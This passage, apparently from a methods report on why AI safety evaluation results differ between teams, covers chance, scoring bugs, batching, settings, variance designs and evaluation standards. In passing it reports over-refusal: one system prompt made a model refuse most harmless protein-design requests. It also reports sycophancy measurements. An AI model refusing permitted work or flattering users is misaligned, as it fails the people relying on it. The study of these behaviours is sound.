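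GSM8K measures ability, so the size of its gap is weak evidence of how far safety scores might move. The causes of the gap also apply to safety tests, which extract answers and limit their length too, but the errors may be harder to notice there. When a large model fails a tenth of grade-school math problems, people suspect a bug. If a length limit cuts off answers to harmful requests before the harmful part, the model looks safer, and nobody knows in advance what the score should be.

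The network ran two more joint exercises in 2025, both on safety. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two models in ten languages. Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, judged the runs consistent enough, and used a single run per language for the results. The paper recommends several runs in every language. The judge model was less dependable, disagreeing with human annotators on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese.

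The other exercise tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges disagreed with annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The simulated tools also caused problems. For example, a fake GitHub search did not support syntax that the real one accepts. In one group of harmless tasks, an agent failed the safety test if it couldn't get a tool to work, so a badly translated tool could lower the agent's safety score.

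### Chance, bugs, settings and real differences

Two teams can get different results for four main reasons, each of which calls for a different check. The difference may be due to chance, or one team's software may contain an error. The teams may have used different settings without knowing it, because neither reported them. Finally, they may have tested different systems or used different test items.

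| Explanation | Check | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the same test several times with the same software | Repeat runs differ as much as the two teams do |
| Software error | Exchange logs, and score one set of answers with both programs | The programs disagree on identical answers, or the logs contain missing or garbled text |
| Unreported setting | Start from one team's set-up and switch one setting at a time to the other team's | The gap closes when a particular setting changes |
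| Real difference | Match the software and settings, then swap the models or the items | The gap follows the model or the items |

Repeating a test can't expose a bug that occurs in every run, such as the missing whitespace token that made Llama-2 look robust to an attack.

Unreported settings are easy to miss because two papers may describe their methods in the same words even when their settings differ. One such setting is image resizing, as in Zhou and Wang's audit of detectors. Another is the company that hosts the model. When Gringras gave Gemini 3 Pro multiple-choice questions through the service OpenRouter, which had a limit of 1,024 output tokens, 3.0% of the answers contained no usable letter, compared with 0.6% through two of Google's own services. The token limit is probably part of the reason for the difference, but readers would not learn about it from a paper that gave only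 the model's name.

A suspicious setting is not always the cause, so testing it is worthwhile. In the part of the agent exercise that measured hacking ability, one model used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at a benchmark called Cybench. When the institutes doubled the budget, the model's success rate barely rose, even though the failures resembled the problem on GSM8K. The model had been spending the tokens on approaches that didn't work.

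### How far apart results can be by chance

Chance alone can often explain small gaps between two teams' results. Suppose a model refuses 75 of 150 requests. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two teams each test this model on 150 requests drawn at random from the same large pool, their results will differ by more than 11 percentage points about once in 20 comparisons. The agent exercise had 156 tasks per model and language, so a pass rate near 50% has a margin of about eight points either way. Seah and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into a two-point difference, which amounts to about three tasks.

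These margins are too wide if both teams use the same requests, as they usually would when trying to reproduce a result. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model refuses request i in any one run. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of the refusal rate between runs on the same n requests is

(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Requests that the model always refuses or always answers add nothing to the variation between runs. If the outcome is a coin toss for 15 of the 150 requests and fixed for the other 135, the standard deviation of the refusal rate is 1.3 percentage points instead of 4.1, and two runs will rarely differ by more than 3.6 points. An eight-point gap between two teams would then need an explanation other than chance, even though their confidence intervals would overlap.

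Totals can also hide how many individual results changed. Suppose one team records 75 refusals and another records 63 on the same requests. If 12 requests changed from a refusal to an answer and none changed the other way, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p is about 0.0005). If 30 changed from a refusal to an answer and 18 changed the other way, the totals are the same, but chance is a plausible explanation (p is about 0.11). The teams need to compare their results request by request to tell which case they have.

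### Random seeds and temperature

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often models change whether they refuse the same request. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds, the numbers that start the sequence of random choices. A judge labeled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

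Depending on the model, 18.4% to 27.7% of prompts received more than one label across 20 answers per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 19.6% at temperature 1. The label of a single answer matched the prompt's most common label 92.4% of the time, and the majority label of three answers matched it 95.0% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends at least three answers per prompt.

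These changes include moves from a refusal to a partial answer, although Larsen describes them as the model refusing in some runs and complying in others. The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, where a partial answer is a natural compromise. A test set with more borderline requests will therefore give noisier results.

The instability affects the overall refusal rate much less than it affects individual prompts. If 7.6% of individual answers differ from the prompt's usual label, the formula above gives the refusal rate a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points on a test with 876 prompts. Two runs at the same settings would normally agree to within about 2.5 points. Larsen warns that evaluators who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is a danger in small tests and close comparisons, but not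 when the gap is ten points on a large set.

The choice of judge had a bigger effect on the overall rate than seeds are likely to have. Two judges labeled the same 35,040 answers from two of the models. By the counts in Larsen's table, Llama 3.1 70B labeled 86.9% of them as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku only 80.3%. (The judges agreed on 89.0% of the answers, although the abstract gives 91.7%.)

An inconsistent judge may also explain some of the changes at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. When Gringras re-scored part of the scaffolding study with the same judge, it gave the same label in 98.3% of 10,870 cases. If Larsen's judge was equally consistent and its errors were spread evenly, about 4% of prompts would change label even if the model wrote five identical answers.

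Raising the temperature can make individual answers less stable without changing the average. In the agent exercise, the Korean institute tested one model at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in how safely it behaved. In the hacking tests, one model did worse at high temperatures and another did not. Seah and colleagues point out that the second model was also run with settings that excluded unlikely tokens, which may have limited the effect. A paper that reports only the temperature may leave out a setting that affects how much temperature matters.

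The same tests offer some guidance on how many runs to do. Each model attempted every task ten times, and the uncertainty in its success rate shrank over the first five attempts but hardly at all after that. On the easier of the two benchmarks, the models had mixed results on about half the tasks (49% for one model and 57% for the other), succeeding on some attempts and failing on others, so a single attempt would not have reliably shown which tasks they could do.

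### Batching

Even at temperature zero, a model's answer can depend on which other requests the server is handling. Servers usually process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

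*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size affects refusals. Three small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, answered prompts at different batch sizes at temperature zero. The labels assigned by automatic scoring changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the capability questions.

A reviewer read 63 apparent changes and found that the model had behaved differently in only 17 of them. The other 46 were scoring mistakes, for example where the model had refused both times in different words. This lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%. At that rate, batching would change one or two results in a test with 876 prompts, which can't explain a gap of several points. Only one person checked the answers, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this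 conclusion.

In a larger test of 15 models, the share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39%, depending on the model. These figures come from automatic scoring without the manual check, so the true rates are probably lower. Overall, safety labels changed about as often as ability labels, so the large difference between them in the first test did not replicate with more models. Changes toward refusal outnumbered changes toward compliance by 159 to 81.

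Kadadekar also used a single type of chip to rerun 55 of the suspicious cases from the first test. With the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, 22 labels changed. Neither the labels nor the text changed with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the changes in these cases. The setting also gives evaluators who use vLLM a direct way to rule out batching.

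### How the scaffolding study changed

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an early 2026 post about the scaffolding study by Gringras, traces the study to the joint math test of 2024. By October 2026, the paper had changed several of the post's figures.

| Result | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| BBQ, open answers | 99.2% | 99.2% |
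| Gap between the two formats | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Reliability of an overall safety score (95% interval) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |
| Share of answers that resist the user's opinion, no scaffold | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Effect of the map-reduce scaffold on safe answers | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |

The format gap on BBQ, the social bias test, shrank by 70% because the multiple-choice score rose. That score is based on 600 answers, so about 68 must have gone from wrong to right. The score for open answers did not change, and neither did the eight scores on the other four benchmarks. If Gringras had collected new answers from the models, at least some of those scores would probably have changed too.

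The most likely cause is therefore a change in how the software extracted or scored the answer letters on BBQ. Gringras found a letter-extraction bug elsewhere in the study that produced a false 48-point gap in scores on facts about AI. If a similar error lowered the first multiple-choice score on BBQ, the software caused most of the original format gap. The direction of the finding replicated, but its size did not.

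The reliability coefficient measures how well differences between the models' average scores would persist with other benchmarks of the same kind. At 0, an overall safety score gives no information about which model is safer in general, and at 1 it ranks the models perfectly. The post concluded from the estimate of 0.000 that reporting each benchmark separately was "a mathematical necessity." That conclusion was too strong even then, because the interval extended to 0.752, which would be fairly good reliability. The new estimate lies well inside the old interval. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to estimate the coefficient precisely, so the two accounts don't really conflict on it.

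The sycophancy figure changed because the revised paper excludes 2,696 records, 2,000 of which were labeled Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model had resisted the user's opinion only 6.0% of the time, so removing it raised the average. In the post, all three scaffolds made the models less sycophantic, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. In the revision, only the scaffold with a critic clearly does so, by 2.1 points, and the other two effects are 0.3 and 0.4 points.

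The mislabeled records probably caused most of that change, since the published figures for the other models hardly moved. Another team testing the real Gemini 3 Pro might have failed to reproduce the first result and looked in vain for a bug in its own software.

The revision also makes weaker claims. The post called the format experiment pre-registered and confirmatory, while the paper now lists it as exploratory, with a design fixed before data collection. The post concluded that the scaffold's effect "was actually a format finding," but the paper now says its comparisons can't separate the effect of format from other causes. Both report the same 7.3-point drop under map-reduce, and the effect stays negative under all 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unusable answers in the paper's main robustness check.

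### How strong the replication record is

Some safety results have held up across studies. The best example is that a blank image made Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B stricter in two separate studies. Singapore's repeated runs in English and Japanese were also consistent.

Other successful replications are weaker evidence than they look. Kadadekar repeated the first batching test on a smaller set of prompts and again found that safety labels changed more often than ability labels (1.68% against 0.42%). But that set contained a higher share of prompts whose labels were likely to change, and the pattern disappeared in the test of 15 models. The repeat test, run under nearly the same conditions as the first, had confirmed a pattern that does not hold for models in general.

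The replication record is modest. A math test is the clearest case of several institutes comparing their scores, finding the cause of a gap and publishing corrected results. Checks on safety results more often come from the original team, and if that team reuses its software, a bug will reappear as reliably as a real effect. The multilingual exercise went further because Japan and Australia ran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin themselves, in slightly different computing environments, but its main results come from one run per language by Singapore.

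The scaffolding study used software built mostly with one of the tested models. According to the post, the strongest possible validation would be to repeat the study with software built on a different model. Such a repeat could still fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Faults in the set-up produced misleading numbers in the math test, the Llama-2 attack and the mislabeled Gemini records. A single failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a safety result until someone has compared the logs.

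## Fixing, randomizing or reporting across settings

Some settings will still change the score after a team has ruled out bugs and chance. The team can hold each setting at one value, draw values at random, or test many values and report the score for each. These designs estimate different quantities, so the right one depends on how the score will be used.

### One fixed setting

Evaluators who fix one setting measure the refusal rate only under that setting. This design takes the least compute because each request needs only one answer. Later teams that use the same setting can also compare new models with published scores without rerunning the old models. Beyer and colleagues argue for consistent set-ups partly for this reason. The automated attack in their comparison needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request at its default settings, so when a team invents its own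 set-up, the next team needs a lot of compute to repeat the results.

A fixed setting may happen to favor one model. *Flaw or Artifact?* reports that relabeling answer options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on a set of science questions. A standard that fixed either labeling would have produced a stable ranking and hidden the reversal.

Developers can also tune a model to a known setting, or try many settings in private and publish the best score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) calculates the expected gain from choosing the best of K settings as the standard deviation of the noise multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. If settings move a score with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of ten settings is expected to score about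 7.7 points above the average one.

Messing also estimates this gain for Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on pairs of answers. If one judge model with one prompt replaced the voters, a developer who submitted 27 variants and published only the best would gain about 56 rating points. Averaging over three judge models and five prompts would reduce the gain to 32.

### What the error bar leaves out

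Suppose evaluators test n items under each of k settings. If both are random draws from larger sets, the variance of the mean score is approximately

S/k + I/n + R/(nk)

S is the variance between settings, and I is the variance between items. R is the remaining variance, which comes from interaction (a setting affecting some items more than others) and from randomness in individual answers.

Take an invented test with 400 items, an item variance of 0.16 and a setting standard deviation of 0.05, so that S is 0.0025. Without the last term, the standard errors are:

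| Sources of error counted | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Items only | √(0.16/400) | 0.020 |
| Items and one setting | √(0.0025 + 0.16/400) | 0.054 |
| Items and ten settings | √(0.0025/10 + 0.16/400) | 0.025 |

Most papers that give an error bar would report the first figure, which corresponds to a 95% margin of about 4 points. But when only one setting is tested, the margin for the average over all settings is more than 10 points. Adding items barely narrows it, since 4,000 items under one setting still give a standard error of 0.050. Asking for several answers to each request, as Larsen recommends, reduces only the last term.

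Messing shows this problem in the Chatbot Arena data. With 2,000 matches, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because adding matches narrowed each interval around the result of a single configuration.

The extra variance matters only if the claim covers settings that weren't tested. If a product has one system prompt and the evaluators used it, S isn't an error. Statisticians call a factor "fixed" when the tested values are the only ones of interest, and "random" when they represent other possible values. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random, but temperature and the choice of judge as fixed, because people usually choose those deliberately.

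### Random assignment

Random settings estimate an average over whatever set the evaluators draw from. How much this costs depends on when they make the draw.

Evaluators can draw one setting at random for each run and use it for every item. Over many runs this gives the right average, but a single run is no more precise than one with a fixed setting, and it can't be used to estimate how much the choice of setting affects results.

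Drawing a setting separately for each item gives a much smaller standard error for the same number of answers. With ten settings and 400 items, each setting is used for 40 items, and the settings' effects largely average out within one run. Since each item gets only one answer, the last term becomes R/n. If R is 0.08, the standard error is 0.029, compared with 0.056 when all items share one setting. Testing every item under every setting takes 4,000 answers and lowers the standard error only to 0.026. But with separate draws, the score for any one setting depends on just 40 items, and evaluators can't tell whether a particular refusal came from the request or from the setting.

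When the aim is to compare models, every model should get the same items with the same draws. Any effect the models share then cancels out. If two models each get one setting independently, settings add an error of about 7.1 points to the difference between them. With a shared setting, the error is

√(2S(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the settings' effects on the two models. At r = 0.8 the error is 3.2 points. At r = 0, sharing the setting doesn't help, and a negative correlation makes the error larger. The blank image had nearly equal and opposite effects on two editions of Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, so attaching it for both would distort their comparison by roughly twice its effect on either.

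### FormatSpread and its successors

Evaluators who report across settings can show the range of scores, which settings produced the lowest and highest scores, and which models each setting favors. Testing ten settings takes ten times as many answers as testing one, but two methods from 2023 and 2024 reduce the number needed.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced FormatSpread, which generates layouts with the same meaning by changing the letter case of field labels, the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. The spread is the best score minus the worst. To limit computation, the program uses half of its allotted evaluations to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. In each round it picks a promising layout, allowing for uncertainty in the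 scores so far, and tests it on another small batch of items.

With only ten layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy across 53 classification tasks was 7.5 percentage points, and one of the Llama-2 models had a spread of 76 points. Layouts that worked well for one model often didn't for another. When Llama-2 13B or 70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points under a different layout 14.1% of the time. In most of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. These models are old, and the tests measured accuracy with worked examples in the prompt, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how much layout changes refusal rates today.

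A spread is also hard to compare between papers because it grows with the number of settings tried. If the setting effects are normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected spread between the best and worst settings is about 8 points for three settings, 15 for ten and 25 for a hundred. Noise widens the spread further. In the invented test with R = 0.08, ten settings with no average effect would still produce a spread of about 4 points.

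*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the whole distribution of scores across prompt templates, not only the lowest and highest. Mizrahi and colleagues had earlier suggested averaging over many templates, which takes a lot of computation if every item is tested with every template. Maia Polo and colleagues test a small, balanced sample of template–item pairs and predict the rest. Their model assigns each template a value for how much it helps and each item a value for how hard it is, then converts the difference into a probability of success. For 100 templates on the MMLU exam questions, this produced accurate estimates with about as much computation as two ordinary tests.

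They interpret the median as typical performance, the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get, and the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve. For attack success rates, the 95th percentile would represent what a skilled attacker could achieve. But their model has no term for a template that helps with some items and hurts with others. Since rewording can change individual refusals in both directions, the method could estimate the average refusal rate well and still miss specific requests that get through.

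More recent work draws new wordings at random. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many rewordings are needed for a stable mean and variance of scores, and finds that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still sensitive to phrasing. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tests synonyms and changes in sentence structure separately on 23 models to show which kind of rewording matters.

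*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, illustrates how much work it takes to test several wordings of each question. Following Lior and colleagues, it used up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts per model and 36,227 answers across all models. Two judge models scored every answer. The model that wrote the rewordings repeatedly failed on two questions, so their word order was changed mechanically instead.

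Messing also suggests running a small pilot to estimate each part of the variance and calculate where more spending would help most. One example uses 141 answers to requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which also paid Messing's salary. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

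In that example, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the judge's prompt for less than 0.5%. The models' answers stayed the same and only the judging varied, so these figures don't measure the effect of rewording the requests sent to the models.

### Which settings belong in the set

Any average or range depends on which settings the evaluators include, and one bad setting can dominate it. Messing tested five prompts on MMLU. One of them left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Without that prompt, prompt-related terms explained 2.7% of the variance. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

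Messing excluded it under a general rule that prompt variants must keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of 15 small models, similarly excluded one changed format when calculating its spread because the results reflected a problem with the scoring software.

Evaluators should fix the scorer before they test more settings, since averaging over a bug doesn't remove it. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.005 when a judge replaced the rigid scoring method. Evaluators should also write down their rule for excluding settings before they see the scores, so that they can't drop a setting because it makes their model look bad.

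### Specification curves

Analyzing the answers also involves choices, such as how to count unusable ones. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains that a specification curve starts from an explicit list of reasonable combinations of choices. The researcher computes the result for each combination, plots the results from lowest to highest, and marks underneath which choices produced each one. This takes little compute because every combination uses the same answers.

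Gringras listed 29 such choices in advance for the scaffolding study. The main curve varied only three of them. Across its 18 combinations, the odds of a safe answer under map-reduce were 0.51 to 0.73 times the odds without a scaffold. A broader curve varied nine choices, and map-reduce lowered the odds in 249 of the 256 combinations that included it.

The scaffold with a critic was less consistent. It slightly lowered the share of safe answers in the main analysis but produced a statistically significant improvement in 74.2% of the combinations in the broader curve. A paper that used only one of those combinations could have reported a clear benefit.

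Researchers disagree about how to interpret these curves. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes using them to look at the estimates themselves, such as the smallest and largest, from using them to see which choices change the result. It finds that scholars tend to favor the second use, although the usual charts don't support it well. The second use is also less likely to mislead when the estimates are safety scores. Finding harm in 249 of 256 combinations doesn't mean there is a 97% probability that map-reduce is harmful, because the combinations share most of their data and weren't drawn at random. A curve also covers only the choices someone listed, and even the broader one here left out most of the 29.

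### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the effects of items, settings and systems together, which is useful when not every item has been tested in every setting. When answers are scored as correct or incorrect, it models the log-odds of success and treats item difficulties as random draws from a distribution. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, applies a mixed model to 22 language models on three benchmarks.

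Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval, so two AI models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A mixed model can narrow the interval for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions.

It can also reveal differences behind equal averages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On problems about logical validity, they were less consistent on each question, but their average scores varied less from question to question.

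To include settings, an evaluator could write

log-odds of refusal = model + item + setting + (model × setting) + (item × setting)

The model × setting term shows whether a setting favors particular models, and the item × setting term shows whether it affects only some requests. But the estimates are imprecise with few settings. With three settings, the 95% interval for the settings' standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate, and with ten it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, assuming the effects are normal and other noise is negligible.

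### The reliability coefficient G

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, summarizes these variances in one number, the reliability coefficient that Gringras reported for the scaffolding study. Let V be the variance of the true differences between models and E the error variance. Then

G = V / (V + E)

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the conventional thresholds of 0.70 for decisions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individuals.

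What counts as error depends on whether the evaluation is used to rank models or to check them against a fixed standard. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) separates relative error, which changes the order of scores, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect every score equally. A system prompt that lowers every model's refusal rate by 10 points doesn't affect the ranking, but it could make every model fail the standard.

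Gringras estimates G at 0.251 (interval 0.000 to 0.879), treating both scaffolds and benchmarks as random factors. The published variance of the true differences is about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, so a G of 0.251 implies an error of about 4.5 points. The interval is wide because only five models had data on all four benchmarks. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, but the interval included zero in every version.

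Most of the error came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others, so adding scaffolds would do little to reduce it. Gringras projects that a study with 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would reach a G of 0.51. If nearly all the error comes from benchmarks, reaching 0.80 would take almost 50 benchmarks.

Scores on these four benchmarks can be reliable despite the low value. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that holding a factor fixed moves its interaction from the error into the true score, which raises the coefficient but narrows the claim. Treating the four benchmarks as fixed would give a G of around 0.9, by a rough calculation from Gringras's figures. The average over those four benchmarks could then rank these models consistently across scaffolds but still be a poor predictor of their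 results on a fifth benchmark.

G is also low whenever models score similarly, even if they are all safe. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior?*, a safety measure had a G of 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed.

### Average or worst case

The average across settings uses all the data, and no single odd setting can determine it. It is a good measure of problems that people run into by accident, such as false refusals. But if an operator or attacker can choose the wording, image size or system prompt, the result from the weakest setting is closer to the real risk.

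"Worst case" can also mean either the score under the single worst setting or the score when a request counts as a failure if the model complies under any setting. The second score can be far worse. In Heverin's rewording test, GPT-4.1 refused nearly every version, but it complied with at least one version of almost a third of the original requests. The second score is closer to what an attacker who can retry would achieve.

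Results for the worst single setting and for failures under at least one setting both get worse as evaluators try more settings, and both include noise. Evaluators can identify the worst setting on half the items and measure it on the other half. For failures under at least one setting, they need to report the number of tries and repeat the unchanged request the same number of times as a control. Randomly chosen settings can easily miss a rare weakness. If 2% of settings disable a safeguard, ten random settings will miss all of them 82% of the time.

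As with any refusal score, evaluators also need to report false refusals under the same settings.

### Equal or deployment-based weights

Weighting all settings equally is simple and doesn't require private data about how people use a product. But the result depends on which settings are listed. If three of ten settings are nearly identical templates, what is effectively one template gets 30% of the weight for no good reason.

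An evaluation can also weight each setting by its share of real use instead of weighting all settings equally. Suppose an attack succeeds on 4% of requests in a product's main setting, which handles 95% of the traffic, and on 40% in an older setting that handles the rest. The equally weighted average is 22%, and the traffic-weighted average is 5.8%.

For false refusals, traffic weights seem clearly better, since they estimate how often ordinary users have a problem. For attacks, they can be dangerously reassuring, because attackers who discover the older setting will move to it and the weights will no longer describe their behavior. The older setting's 40% should therefore appear in the results whatever its share of traffic. Traffic also changes when a company adds a feature or a large customer, so evaluators should publish the score for each setting and let others apply new weights.

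### Identical settings or each model's best

Giving every model identical settings prevents a team from putting more effort into its own model's prompt than into the others'. But identical text isn't always an equivalent input, because models need different chat templates, and one model's template would handicap another. Even among acceptable layouts, Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between what worked for different models.

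Choosing the best setting for each model avoids this handicap, and it makes sense for measuring dangerous abilities, where the concern is how much a determined user could get out of the model. But the best setting is hard to find. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the prompt that most often ranked first typically did so in no more than 60% of the evaluations, even with 200 examples. A team should therefore give every model the same search budget, choose the setting on one set of items and report the score on another.

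For refusals, it isn't clear what "best" means. If it means the fewest harmful answers, the best system prompt may be "When in doubt, refuse", which made Amazon's Nova Pro refuse most harmless protein-design requests. A reasonable compromise for most comparisons is to use each developer's recommended template and system prompt, and to vary everything else the same way for every model.

### Ranking, approval and failure-finding

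The choices above lead to a different design for each purpose.

| Purpose | Settings to test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The same random draws for every model | Average difference between models, with settings included in the interval |
| Approving a deployment | Every configuration the product will use | A score for each configuration, and a limit that each must meet |
| Finding failures | A search for the weakest settings | The failures, and how much searching it took to find them |

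For a ranking, the differences between models' scores matter more than the scores themselves, so it is worth testing every model on the same randomly drawn settings. The uncertainty intervals still have to account for settings that affect some models more than others. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 17 models on computer tasks, where the setting is the software that runs the model as an agent. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models on the leaderboard. After Messing accounted for the choice of software, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

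Approval applies to a particular product. If that product has three configurations, evaluators can test all three and don't need to generalize to other settings. Averaging the results could hide an unsafe configuration. Gringras proposes a scorecard with one row for each kind of safety and one column for each configuration, and deliberately omits an overall score. The scorecard works less well when customers write their own system prompts, since nobody can list them all. The developer then needs a random sample of realistic prompts to estimate typical behavior, and a separate search for prompts that cause unsafe behavior.

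Evaluators who are looking for failures to fix can bias their search as much as they like. FormatSpread, for example, searches for the worst layout. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) goes further by keeping a variant of a question only if at least one of seven models got it wrong in four attempts each. This produced 315 families of five prompts, all aimed at known weaknesses.

When evaluators build a test set by keeping questions that models failed, they can't use its failure rate to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. The test set may also be unfair to the models whose mistakes determined which questions stayed. To estimate how common a discovered weakness is, evaluators have to apply the setting that exposed it to new requests not used in the search.

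## What evaluation standards ask for

Under official guidance on AI evaluation, evaluators can mostly choose their own settings but should document their choices. Scoring is the main exception, because the institutes behind the joint tests of 2024 and 2025 now want evaluators to score every model the same way. Their advice covers tests of ability but not refusal tests.

### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

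In January 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that evaluate AI, and NIST invited comments on it until March 31. In July, the international institutes' guide still linked to this first draft.

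According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST cautions in the draft's advice on statistics that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, even though variation in them can affect the results. The draft describes two sources of variation, the random sampling of answers and the choice of test items.

Neither source includes the variation between settings, so an evaluator could account for both and still publish an interval far too narrow for a claim about other prompt layouts. NIST also discusses sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators change a setting and run the test again. These analyses could measure the variation between settings.

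NIST treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Box Commons, a group that wants independent bodies to certify agents' behavior, writes in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that NIST also counts scaffolds, token budgets and stopping rules as protocol settings for agents. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the choice of whether to allow internet access also matters, because a model might look up the answers.

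NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals. Two teams with different totals could then compare their results item by item. NIST also describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

### The same scoring for every model

The institutes' guide is *Best Practice*. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published it under a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network found the extraction and token-limit problems in the joint math test. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the guide as the Network's first. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and it builds on NIST's draft.

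The Network separates how evaluators obtain answers from how they score them. Evaluators should score every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. How far they should standardize prompts and inference settings depends on the goal. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to it, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about the model's ability.

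The guide's example of when to keep prompts constant is muddled. It recommends constant prompts for testing whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model, but that test requires at least two prompts. A more natural use of constant prompts is comparing how several models handle the same input.

The scoring rule is sensible, but scoring every model the same way can still favor one of them. This happened with the judge in Chouldechova and colleagues' example and with the rule that misread Llama 4's long replies in Gringras's study.

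The Network also tells evaluators to check judges against human labels on a representative sample. If the evaluation compares models, the sample needs enough answers from each model to show both the harmful answers a judge misses and the harmless ones it flags.

The table compares the Network's advice on several settings with effects that earlier studies measured.

| Setting | What the Network recommends | A measured effect |
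|---|---|---|
| Judge | Use the same one for every model and check it against people | Larsen: two judges labeled 86.9% and 80.3% of the same answers as refusals |
| Prompt layout | Fix or adapt it, depending on the goal, and record it | Beyer and colleagues: an attack succeeded on 77% or 85% of requests, depending on the chat template |
| Temperature | Document and justify the choice | Larsen: 9.5% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 19.6% at temperature 1 |
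| Company hosting the model | Document it | Gringras: 3.0% or 0.6% of answers were unusable |
| System prompt | Not named | Weidener and colleagues: Nova Pro refused 0.6% or 86.7% of requests |
| Attached image | Not named | Zhang and colleagues: Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% or 74.1% of harmless requests |
| Text cleaning | Not named | Shill and Nandi: a detector flagged 98% of altered human texts before cleaning and about 1% after |

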